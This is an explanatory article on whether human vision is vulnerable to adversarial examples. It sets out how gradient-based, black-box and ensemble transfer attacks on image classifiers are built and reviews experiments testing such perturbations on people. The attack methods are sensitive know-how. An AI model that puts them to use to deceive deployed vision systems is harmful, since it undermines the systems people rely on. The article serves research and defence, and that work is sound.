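# Whether human perception has adversarial examples like neural networks do

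## What an adversarial example is and how to look for one in people

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a perceiver or a classifier err. In the best-known cases, a researcher starts with a photograph that a neural network (a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, its weights) labels correctly. The researcher then calculates slight changes to the pixel values that make the network confidently mislabel the picture, though it looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they altered a few randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled them all ostriches.

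It is much less clear whether people have the same kind of weakness. Optical illusions show that people misperceive things, but illusions rarely look like faint noise on an ordinary photograph, and their inventors did not find them by running a calculation against a classifier, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Researchers have since variously concluded that people have no such weakness, a slight one or a strong one. They disagree partly because they alter the pictures in different ways and give viewers different tasks.

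### How an attack on a classifier works

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each category it has learned, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) explains that any change to the image, even a little more red in a single pixel, shifts those probabilities slightly.

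Training relies on the same kind of sensitivity. For each weight, the computer works out which direction of change would reduce the network's error (the gradient), moves the weight a little that way, and repeats. This is gradient descent. An attacker holds the weights fixed and applies the procedure to the pixels. Write x for the image and d for the perturbation, the change added to it pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the d that will

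minimise −log P(target | x + d), with the size of d at most ε.

P(target | x + d) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong category when it receives the altered image. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so lowering it raises the probability of the wrong category. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget.

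Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The more common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by as much as 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The other is Euclidean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the standard limits for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images, as 8/255 by largest change and 0.5 by Euclidean size, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 produces a Euclidean size of about 1.74, so the Euclidean limit is much stricter. If the change is spread evenly, that limit allows a little over 2 levels per value.

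A toy case based on an argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why budgets this small can be enough. A classifier computes a score s, which is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values plus a constant, and gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). Every weight is either +0.00002 or −0.00002. A picture of a cat has a score of −4, so the probability of "dog" is 1.8%. An attacker with a budget of 2 raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by 2 and lowers the rest by 2. For example, three neighbouring values of 120, 64 and 200, with weights plus, minus and plus, become 122, 62 and 202. Each change adds only 0.00004 to the score, but all 150,528 together add about 6, which raises the score to about 2 and the probability of "dog" to 88%.

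Random noise of the same size would barely change this classifier's score. If each value moved up or down by 2 at random, with equal probability, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.016.

Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, so the toy case does not fully explain them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that a network's response is less linear along the path toward an adversarial example than along a random path, the reverse of what the simple account would predict. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list several rival explanations and still call the origin of the phenomenon mysterious. Because deep networks are not linear, an attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the preprint of their paper, Elsayed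 and colleagues describe steps of 2 levels per pixel value. After every step they clip the result, moving any value more than ε from the original back to that limit.

How easily people notice a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which half the pictures contained perturbations, and participants, who knew that some did, had to say which. With one recent attack, they flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

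### Targets, transfer and defence

The attack above is targeted, meaning that it is meant to produce one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any mistake, by making the right answer less probable. Targeted perturbations are more informative for research on people, because a picture that is merely harder to make out will also produce mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for those mistakes to lean toward the category the attacker picked.

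Computing the gradient requires the network's design and weights. An attack with that access is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the options for a black-box attack. An attacker who can submit images and see the network's outputs can use them to train a copy of the network, or can search by trial and error without a gradient. An attacker who cannot submit images must rely on transfer, meaning that a perturbation designed against one model also affects another.

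Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in the first experiments: a fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on a separate set of images. The transfer rate ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, and it is far lower when the second model has to give the attacker's chosen answer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A targeted perturbation designed on one network made another network give the target label in at most 4% of cases.

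Their remedy was to attack an ensemble, which means searching for one perturbation that works on several networks at once. The guess is that a pattern that fools many different networks probably exploits something they share, and so is more likely to fool another. Perturbations designed on four networks produced the target label on the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. They were also larger than the single-network perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 levels compared with about 23, although enlarging the single-network perturbations had not helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, later varied the ensemble from 1 to 64 networks and found that success on unseen networks rises with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling adds roughly the same number of percentage points.

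The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network is shown perturbed images as it learns and trained to label them correctly. The formal version, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Madry and colleagues, nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one finds the most damaging perturbation within the size limit, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce the error on it. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of the method to cut a network's error on adversarial images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

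A decade of further work has made networks much more robust but has not eliminated the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues describe a standard network, trained without such protection, that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison labels 75.28% correctly under attack at the same limit, but it is less accurate on clean images than the best standard network, at 93.6% compared with 99.5%.

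A network can also resist small perturbations and still categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks that stay correct on 42% to 62% of images under attack at 4/255. They generated pictures on which two of the networks sharply disagreed and asked people to choose between the two answers. People largely agreed with each other, but each network matched their choices only about as often as chance, roughly half the time, on the pictures made to set it against another network. So the category boundaries of these networks, where their answer changes from one category to another, still differ from ours.

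### Why experiments on people need a stand-in

Nobody can run the attack directly on a person, because computing the gradient requires the brain's equivalent of the weights, which nobody has. Simple trial and error looks hopeless too. Testing the pixel values of a 224 by 224 image one at a time would take 150,528 judgments for a single step, or about 84 hours at two seconds each, and no observer would notice a two-level change in one pixel anyway. By comparison, participants in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues gave between 140 and 950 answers in total.

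Researchers can get round this by treating the person as one more black box, designing the perturbation on models and then testing it on people. Elsayed and colleagues used an ensemble of ten networks. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurs the image away from its centre, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail that people never receive. They also merged ImageNet's fine categories into six familiar ones (dog, cat, spider, snake, broccoli and cabbage), since few participants would know a Chesapeake Bay retriever by name. For the main comparison, they kept only the images that fooled all ten networks. Before testing people, they tried their perturbations on two other networks, where the attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

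Veerabadran and colleagues used much the same method, with six networks for most of their experiments. Many participants worked online, where the researchers didn't know their screens or viewing distances, so the researchers designed the perturbations to keep working when the image was rotated, rescaled or shifted. They could not detect a reliable benefit from the blurring layer.

Failures are hard to interpret with this indirect method. If a perturbation moves people's answers in the intended direction, it has transferred. If it doesn't, people may be resistant to adversarial examples in general, or they may be susceptible to other perturbations that no current network can help find. Elsayed and colleagues left both possibilities open for observers with unlimited viewing time.

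### What the definition has to leave open

Many papers describe adversarial examples as changes that fool machines but that people cannot see, and Salvatore and colleagues open their paper in roughly those terms. This shorthand is harmless when the subject is machines, but it rules out human adversarial examples before anyone has run an experiment. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made two points about the definition.

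First, an adversarial example causes a mistake, which is different from a departure from human judgment. They illustrate this with the task of deciding whether a number is prime. A person in a hurry will often get the answer wrong, and a good program should give the correct answer rather than the person's. If "adversarial" meant "differs from what people say", people could never fall for an adversarial example, because whatever they said would count as right.

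The perturbation also need not be invisible. Changing a person's answer about what a picture shows normally means changing what they perceive, so requiring an imperceptible change would exclude the successful cases. In their main comparison, Elsayed and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 32, which participants could notice on the screen.

Both points require a standard for what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the clean image and assumed that a small perturbation doesn't change the true category. That is a reasonable working rule, but it becomes less reliable when nobody can say what the altered image really shows.

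### The tools of the human experiments

Most of these experiments use forced choice, meaning that the participant must pick one of the answers offered, such as "cat" or "dog", even when unsure. The chance level is the accuracy expected from someone who gets no useful information from the picture. It is 1/k when there are k answers, so 50% with two. Forced choice is useful because it can detect small effects. If people were asked to describe an altered picture of a cat freely, they might say "cat" every time, and the data would not show a slight bias toward "dog".

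Small effects still take many answers to detect. With 2,500 independent answers, the standard error of a proportion near 50% is one percentage point, so a true rate of 52% would be barely distinguishable from 50%. Inattentive participants also move the result toward 50%, so experimenters include trials with an obvious answer and exclude people who fail them.

Forced choice can also hide what a participant saw, since someone who takes the altered cat for a fox can only answer "cat" or "dog". A "cannot tell" button, which Borji (2026) includes in the test protocol of *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, partly fixes this and helps to separate recognition from guessing. Reznik and colleagues instead had participants mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

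Another method is to show a picture briefly and follow it with a mask, which interrupts the processing that would otherwise continue after the picture has gone. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw the picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. People make errors under these conditions even on clean pictures, so a small change in the error rate becomes measurable. The short exposure also limits the time for feedback between brain areas. Researchers believe this brings human vision closer to the networks in the ensemble, where information flows in one direction only. However, the result applies directly only to people who have had just a glimpse of the picture.

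Any pattern laid over a picture makes it somewhat harder to recognise, so extra errors alone are weak evidence of adversarial structure. The standard control is to flip the perturbation top to bottom before adding it. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It has little effect on networks, and in tests by Elsayed and colleagues it changed the answers of the two held-out networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Borji instead uses random noise with the same Euclidean size as the perturbation but a different texture.

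Flipping the perturbation does not rule out every other explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the upright perturbation might cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one happens to miss them. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem with a further condition in which neither answer on offer is right. For example, they might show an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and ask whether it is a cat or a dog. Obscuring parts of an airplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog", so if people lean toward "dog", the perturbation itself must contain something they take as evidence of a dog.

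## The view that human vision does not share the weakness

The strong version of this view holds that no small change to a photograph of a cat would make people see a truck, even if the attacker knew everything about the viewer's brain. A weaker version holds only that perturbations designed to fool neural networks don't change people's answers. Experiments can test the weaker version, but the strong version also needs a reason to think that human vision differs from neural networks in a way that rules out such errors. The most detailed argument for such a difference is about geometry.

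### People keep naming the object

The clearest evidence comes from showing people and networks the same attacked pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which six people sorted photographs that an attack had covered with geometric patterns into ten very different categories. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. Networks choosing among the same ten categories often lost much of their accuracy from the easy level onward, although one with adversarial fine-tuning did much better. The test was small, with six people and 25 pictures per level, but the gap between people and networks was large.

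Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, looked for a similar split in brain activity. They made two altered versions of each of 40 photographs. One had a slight perturbation that made AlexNet put it in a wrong category with high confidence. The other looked like noise to people, but AlexNet put it in the photograph's own category with 99% confidence. Three volunteers, one of them an author, viewed all 120 pictures in a scanner. For each version, the researchers measured how much the brain's response differed between every pair of the 40 pictures, then compared that pattern of differences with the pattern for the originals. In the early visual areas, the pattern for the perturbed photographs was closer to the originals' than the pattern for the noise was, which fits what people report seeing.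 AlexNet's intermediate layers did not fit its output in the same way, since none of them grouped the noise with the photographs even though its final answer did. Three people is very few, though, and their only task was to judge whether each picture showed an animal.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice altered images, which is a separate question from whether the alterations mislead them. In the study, 346 people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images came from six attacks that recolour or redraw a picture with no limit on the change to each pixel. Real images averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, while altered ones averaged between −0.52 and −1.69. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92% of images, also produced the most conspicuous pictures. People readily spotted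 alterations that fooled a network, but they were not asked to name the objects. The paper's definition of an adversarial example already requires that people would still give it the original label.

That assumption sometimes fails, because images altered to fool a network can also mislead people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best adversarially trained network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Three team members then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. Their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the clean versions. Using these answers and those of the AI model GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer recognisably showed the labelled object, and 39% of these misled most of the human raters into the same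 wrong answer as the network. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at the same limit, in which people mostly took a perturbed image of a house for a road and one of a sea for a mountain.

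Given these exceptions, the claim looks strongest for perturbations designed on standard networks, which bias people's answers only slightly, if at all, and weakest for those designed on adversarially trained networks, which can change people's answers a great deal.

### The geometric argument

Salvatore and colleagues locate the difference in how much of the space of possible images a network would call a cat. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image make it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like television static. For a category c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images x that satisfy

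P(c | x) > 0.9.

In words, it contains everything the network confidently assigns to the category, whether or not a person would see the object there.

To sample this set, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and ask in how many directions the resulting images spread out. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the sample along its independent directions, the ratio is

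(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. As a check, the researchers compare each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the sample with its distance to the second nearest, because the two distances become almost equal as the dimension grows. This method underestimates high dimensions when the sample is limited.

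For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural photographs in a category, the two figures were about 10 and 20. The gap was wider for the larger images in ImageNet, where a standard network's set had more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The sets for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, had more than 135,000 dimensions, and a string of gibberish gave as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

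The dimension matters because a set that spreads in almost every direction leaves few places far from it. A random point in a room is probably some way from a thin wire but close to a sponge that fills the room. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

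(D − d)/6 + a term that shrinks as the ellipsoid gets larger.

Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, which is the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even 50 is far more than an attacker needs, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model therefore shows which way the effect goes but not how large it is.

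The researchers therefore tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from one with no resistance to attack to some that stay correct more than 70% of the time. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay farther from those sets. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from natural photographs followed the same trend. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of around 250, but in a few of their lowest-dimensional categories the sampled images began to look like a horse, a deer or a dog. The correlation is more interesting because nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets, but adversarial training might produce both the robustness and the lower dimension.

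The human figure is much less well supported than the network's. The network's figure comes from a search that starts in noise and keeps whatever the network accepts. Nobody has searched human perception in the same way, so the human figure rests on the photographs in a data set. A standard network also classifies most of those photographs confidently, so an estimate based on them alone would give it a dimension of about 10 as well. People also recognise cats in line drawings, in photographic negatives and through a lot of interference on a screen, so the set of images that people would call a cat must be larger than the set of cat photographs. That set seems very unlikely to have anywhere near 3,060 dimensions, because the images sampled from standard networks look like static to people. But its dimension is unknown, and so is the distance from an ordinary photograph to the nearest picture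 that people would call something else.

### Guessing a machine's answer

The experiments in Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) seemed at first to count against a sharp divide between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, showed them pictures it had mislabelled and asked them to guess its answers. There were eight experiments, seven with 200 participants and one with 400. Four used abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved until AlexNet classified them as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled a bagel. The others used television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine's answers more often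 than chance would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that way of counting. In a test with 48 pictures and 48 labels to choose from, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on just two pictures, and half of those who matched it on one were counted too. About 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they were blindfolded. They instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the machine gave the same answer.

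| Pictures | Answers to choose from | Zhou and Firestone: people above chance | Dujmović and colleagues: average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, "guess the machine's label" | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
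| Television static | Eight pictures for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance throughout but mostly modest. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on 24 or more pictures. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like one.

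Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, they kept ten of the evolved patterns and changed only the wrong answers people could choose from. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, 100 people chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can have that shape. Across the ten patterns, this group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people, for whom the wrong options were picked at random, agreed with it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident with 1,000 labels available.

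Agreement also depended on the choice of picture. Each of the same ten categories had five evolved patterns, from which other participants had picked the most and least typical. Agreement was well above chance for the most typical patterns and below chance for the least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. Patterns that a network classified as handwritten digits produced agreement close to the chance level of 10%, compared with about 26% for patterns designed on ImageNet networks. When the researchers generated new static-like images on two ImageNet networks and asked people to pick which of three matched a category, people did no better than chance on any image.

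Their last experiment used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If the networks were all responding to something that people also see, people should have agreed with them more often. When the wrong answers offered were plausible, agreement fell slightly below chance.

Even strong agreement would not have shown that anyone was fooled. A person can see that the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel without believing that it is a picture of a bagel. Zhou and Firestone make this distinction themselves, using the example of a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. To be fooled, a person would have to give the wrong answer as their own view of the picture when the right one was available. Most of the evolved patterns had no right answer. In the digit experiment, participants had to choose a digit other than the original, so they could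 see a 4 clearly and still guess that a machine had read it as a 7. The experiments do suggest that people can see some of the features that sway networks. But in one well-known example, a faint perturbation makes a network call a picture of a panda a gibbon, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone would find the gibbon in it.

### Why people might resist

Zhou and Firestone suggest that the panda perturbation may fail on people simply because their eyes cannot resolve it. That would be limited protection, since a change large enough to see could still fool them. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason. People agreed with the network about some patterns but not others, even when the same algorithm had produced them, and networks also misname pictures after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

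Feedback between brain areas may also protect human vision, since it might let a person check a first impression against the picture. Most image classifiers have no counterpart to this feedback. The evidence is indirect: Elsayed and colleagues found small biases when people saw images too briefly for much feedback. More time to look cannot protect people completely, however, because Bartoldson and colleagues note that people given extra time may still misname images designed on robust networks.

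People also learn to see among solid objects, from constantly changing angles. This could help, because a slight rotation or rescaling usually undoes a faint perturbation, as Zhou and Firestone point out. But the rendered objects in their experiments mislead networks from several viewpoints, including an orange whose texture made a network classify it as a power drill. So seeing an object from several sides does not by itself protect a network. The experiments did not test whether learning from solid objects would, because they varied the pictures and not the training.

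A system that uses its eyes for many tasks, such as grasping, walking and recognising faces, may have less use for a faint pattern that merely predicts a label. CLIP is a partial test of this idea because it learns from captions instead of a fixed list of categories, and its sets were still enormous. The evidence is somewhat better for changing what a network learns about each category. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which classifiers that model what pictures of a category look like predicted people's answers better than classifiers that only learn to tell categories apart. Nobody has yet established whether modelling categories this way leads to more humanlike category boundaries on ImageNet.

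Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic images and found that more and better images improve robustness, but slowly. They project that with unlimited data of perfect quality, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, about the same as their estimate for people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Children need nothing close to that much computation, but their visual experience consists of continuous scenes that they can move through and act on, so training on more small labelled pictures is a poor test of what that experience provides.

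### Why some errors under noise imply nearby errors

The most general objection to this view does not depend on how networks work. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) begin with ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures. They make noisy versions of a clean picture by adding to each pixel value a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of these versions that a classifier gets wrong is μ.

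Suppose that the classifier's category boundary is flat, as in the toy example of the cat and the dog. The only part of the noise that matters is then the part pointing straight at the boundary. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate therefore fixes the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

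Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left, which is about −2.33 for 1%. With σ at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The total noise grows with the number of pixels, and a typical noisy version of a 32 by 32 picture is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away from the original. Occasional errors at that distance therefore imply an error more than 20 times closer. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.23 is about one level per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

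Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the distance to their nearest errors fairly well. In one case, a network mislabeled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack found one at 0.189.

Another theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The theorem would apply to a person as well as to a network. The distance grows so slowly as errors become rarer that at one error in a million, with the same noise, it is still only 0.48, just inside the usual Euclidean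 limit for CIFAR-10. No experiment on people could measure an error rate that low.

The theorem, though, concerns the distance to errors from noisy pictures, not from clean ones. A person's errors might all lie among the noisy versions, far from the original photograph. Extending the result to clean pictures requires a roughly flat boundary, which Ford and colleagues checked for networks but nobody has checked for people. In one exception they found among networks, adversarial training made a classifier of handwritten digits more resistant to small perturbations but no better at handling noise.

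The argument also assumes that each picture has a fixed answer. But people sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention, and may name the same noisy picture correctly a minute later. If all of someone's errors were such lapses, there might be no picture that they reliably get wrong, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not determine which wrong answer lies nearby. An error close to a noisy picture of a cat might be "fox" when an attacker wanted "truck". And since people make fewer errors than networks under noise, the bound allows their errors to be farther away, so people could still be much less vulnerable than networks.

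It does undermine the inference that no nearby errors can exist for people because nobody has found one. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because individuals are so hard to target. An experiment would probably miss these weaknesses if its perturbations were designed on networks and its results were averaged over many participants.

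## The view that people share the weakness slightly

Two studies that designed perturbations on networks and averaged answers over many people found a small effect. Participants leaned slightly toward the category that the perturbation was meant to produce, while networks given the same pictures usually switched to it. The researchers, most of them at Google, concluded that people and networks respond to some of the same faint evidence in a picture, but that it affects networks far more.

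### A glimpse of an altered picture

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports an experiment in which 38 people saw pictures briefly, each followed by a mask, and sorted them into categories. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Participants had a little over two seconds after the masks to press one of two buttons. The team had removed photographs whose colour or brightness gave the answer away, such as those with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs.

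The experiment had four conditions. In a session on cats and dogs, they looked like this:

| Condition | Photograph | Perturbation | Right answer on offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | None | Yes |
| Adversarial | A cat | Toward "dog", budget 32 | Yes |
| Flipped | A cat | The same one, upside down | Yes |
| False | An airplane, say | Toward "dog" or "cat", budget 40 | No |

The first three conditions measure mistakes, but extra mistakes on the adversarial pictures might only mean that the upright perturbation does more damage.

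The false condition avoids that problem because it has no right answer for damage to the picture to hide. The researchers pushed half of these pictures toward one answer and half toward the other, so a participant who gets nothing useful from the perturbation will match the target half the time, whether they guess at random or press "dog" every time.

People matched the target significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for the vegetables.

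When the right answer was available, people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The difference from the flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), even though spiders and snakes had shown the largest bias in the false condition. This may be partly because fewer people did that pair: 24 of the 38 participants, compared with 35 for pets and 32 for vegetables.

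Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (a 95% confidence interval). The estimate comes from Experiment 1 of their paper, which is the 2018 experiment with the same 38 people, so it should not count as a second confirmation. They also seem to have treated 91 scores as independent even though most participants supplied more than one, which would make the interval somewhat too narrow.

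In the false condition, people answered fastest on spiders and snakes, where the bias was strongest, and slowest on vegetables. Three groups are too few to establish a correlation between speed and bias. But in an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues also sorted the answers by speed. The bias was significant only among the quick answers. They suggest that people felt more confident when the perturbation worked. When the picture actually showed one of the two animals, a perturbation toward the other tended to slow people down, perhaps because the two sets of features competed.

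A few perturbations changed people's answers much more than the average one did. Four of six people took one perturbed spider for a snake, compared with one of four who saw the clean version. For another picture, all seven people who saw the adversarial version answered "cat", compared with two of seven for the clean version and one of six for the flipped version. The researchers chose these pictures as illustrations, and very few people saw each version, so the results are weak evidence of how often a perturbation works that well.

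Elsayed and colleagues also looked for patterns in how the attack had changed the photographs. Some perturbations broke up an object's edges, and others strengthened them. Some changed textures or altered dark regions, where a small change in pixel value can be easier to see. These were informal impressions, and the team did not test which changes mattered.

### What happens when people can look longer

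The 2018 team thought their effect depended on people seeing the image only briefly. In an email survey after the experiment, 13 people looked at the perturbed spider for longer, and none called it a snake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues concluded in their slides for a talk that September, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), that the transfer "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. However, they published one altered picture of a cat that still looks like a dog after long viewing, though one can ask whether the category of such a picture has really changed.

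A later test suggests the conclusion was premature. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 50 people online to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on adversarial pictures and 8.9% on the controls. The 4.6-point difference is within the range they give for a brief glimpse, so the extra time did not obviously make the perturbations harmless.

Veerabadran and colleagues took this as a sign that hidden detail might explain some of the original effect, not as support for their hypothesis. An ear that is hard to make out stays hard to make out however long someone looks. The false condition rules out this explanation for the bias it measured, but the 2018 team ran it only with brief exposures and at a budget of 40. To show that perturbations carry evidence of the target in ordinary viewing, Veerabadran's team needed a test that worked without a time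 limit and with much smaller changes.

There was some reason to expect that smaller changes would also affect people. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that an image of a cat perturbed toward "dog" looked somewhat more dog-like to them even at a budget of 8. The resemblance also seemed to grow as they used more networks to design the perturbation, from one to five to ten.

### Comparing two versions of one picture

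When people have enough time to look at a photograph, they name it by its main content, and their answers don't show any influence a faint perturbation might have. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and asking which looked more like a cat, or some other target. Both versions had the same main content, so it could not determine the choice. They stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16.

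The team ran three such experiments online. Each participant made 96 comparisons and answered eight check questions with obvious answers, such as whether a clean cat or a clean dog was more cat-like. Failing one check ended the session in Experiments 2 and 3, and failing two ended it in Experiment 4. The table uses "cat" as the example target. The bottom row gives the 95% interval for the share of answers in the predicted direction, over all four budgets.

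| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A cat | Something else | Something else |
| One version | Perturbed to be more cat-like | Perturbed toward "cat" | Perturbed toward "cat" |
| Other version | Perturbed to be less cat-like | Same perturbation, flipped left to right | Perturbed toward "truck" |
| Question | More cat-like? | More cat-like? | More cat-like? or More truck-like? |
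| Participants | 389 | 396 | 389 |
| As predicted | 53–55% | 55–57% | 55–57% |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since one picture of a cat can look more cat-like than another. But a perturbation could create this difference just by sharpening or blurring the animal. People would then pick the sharper cat, and we couldn't tell from their choices whether the perturbation contained anything specific to cats.

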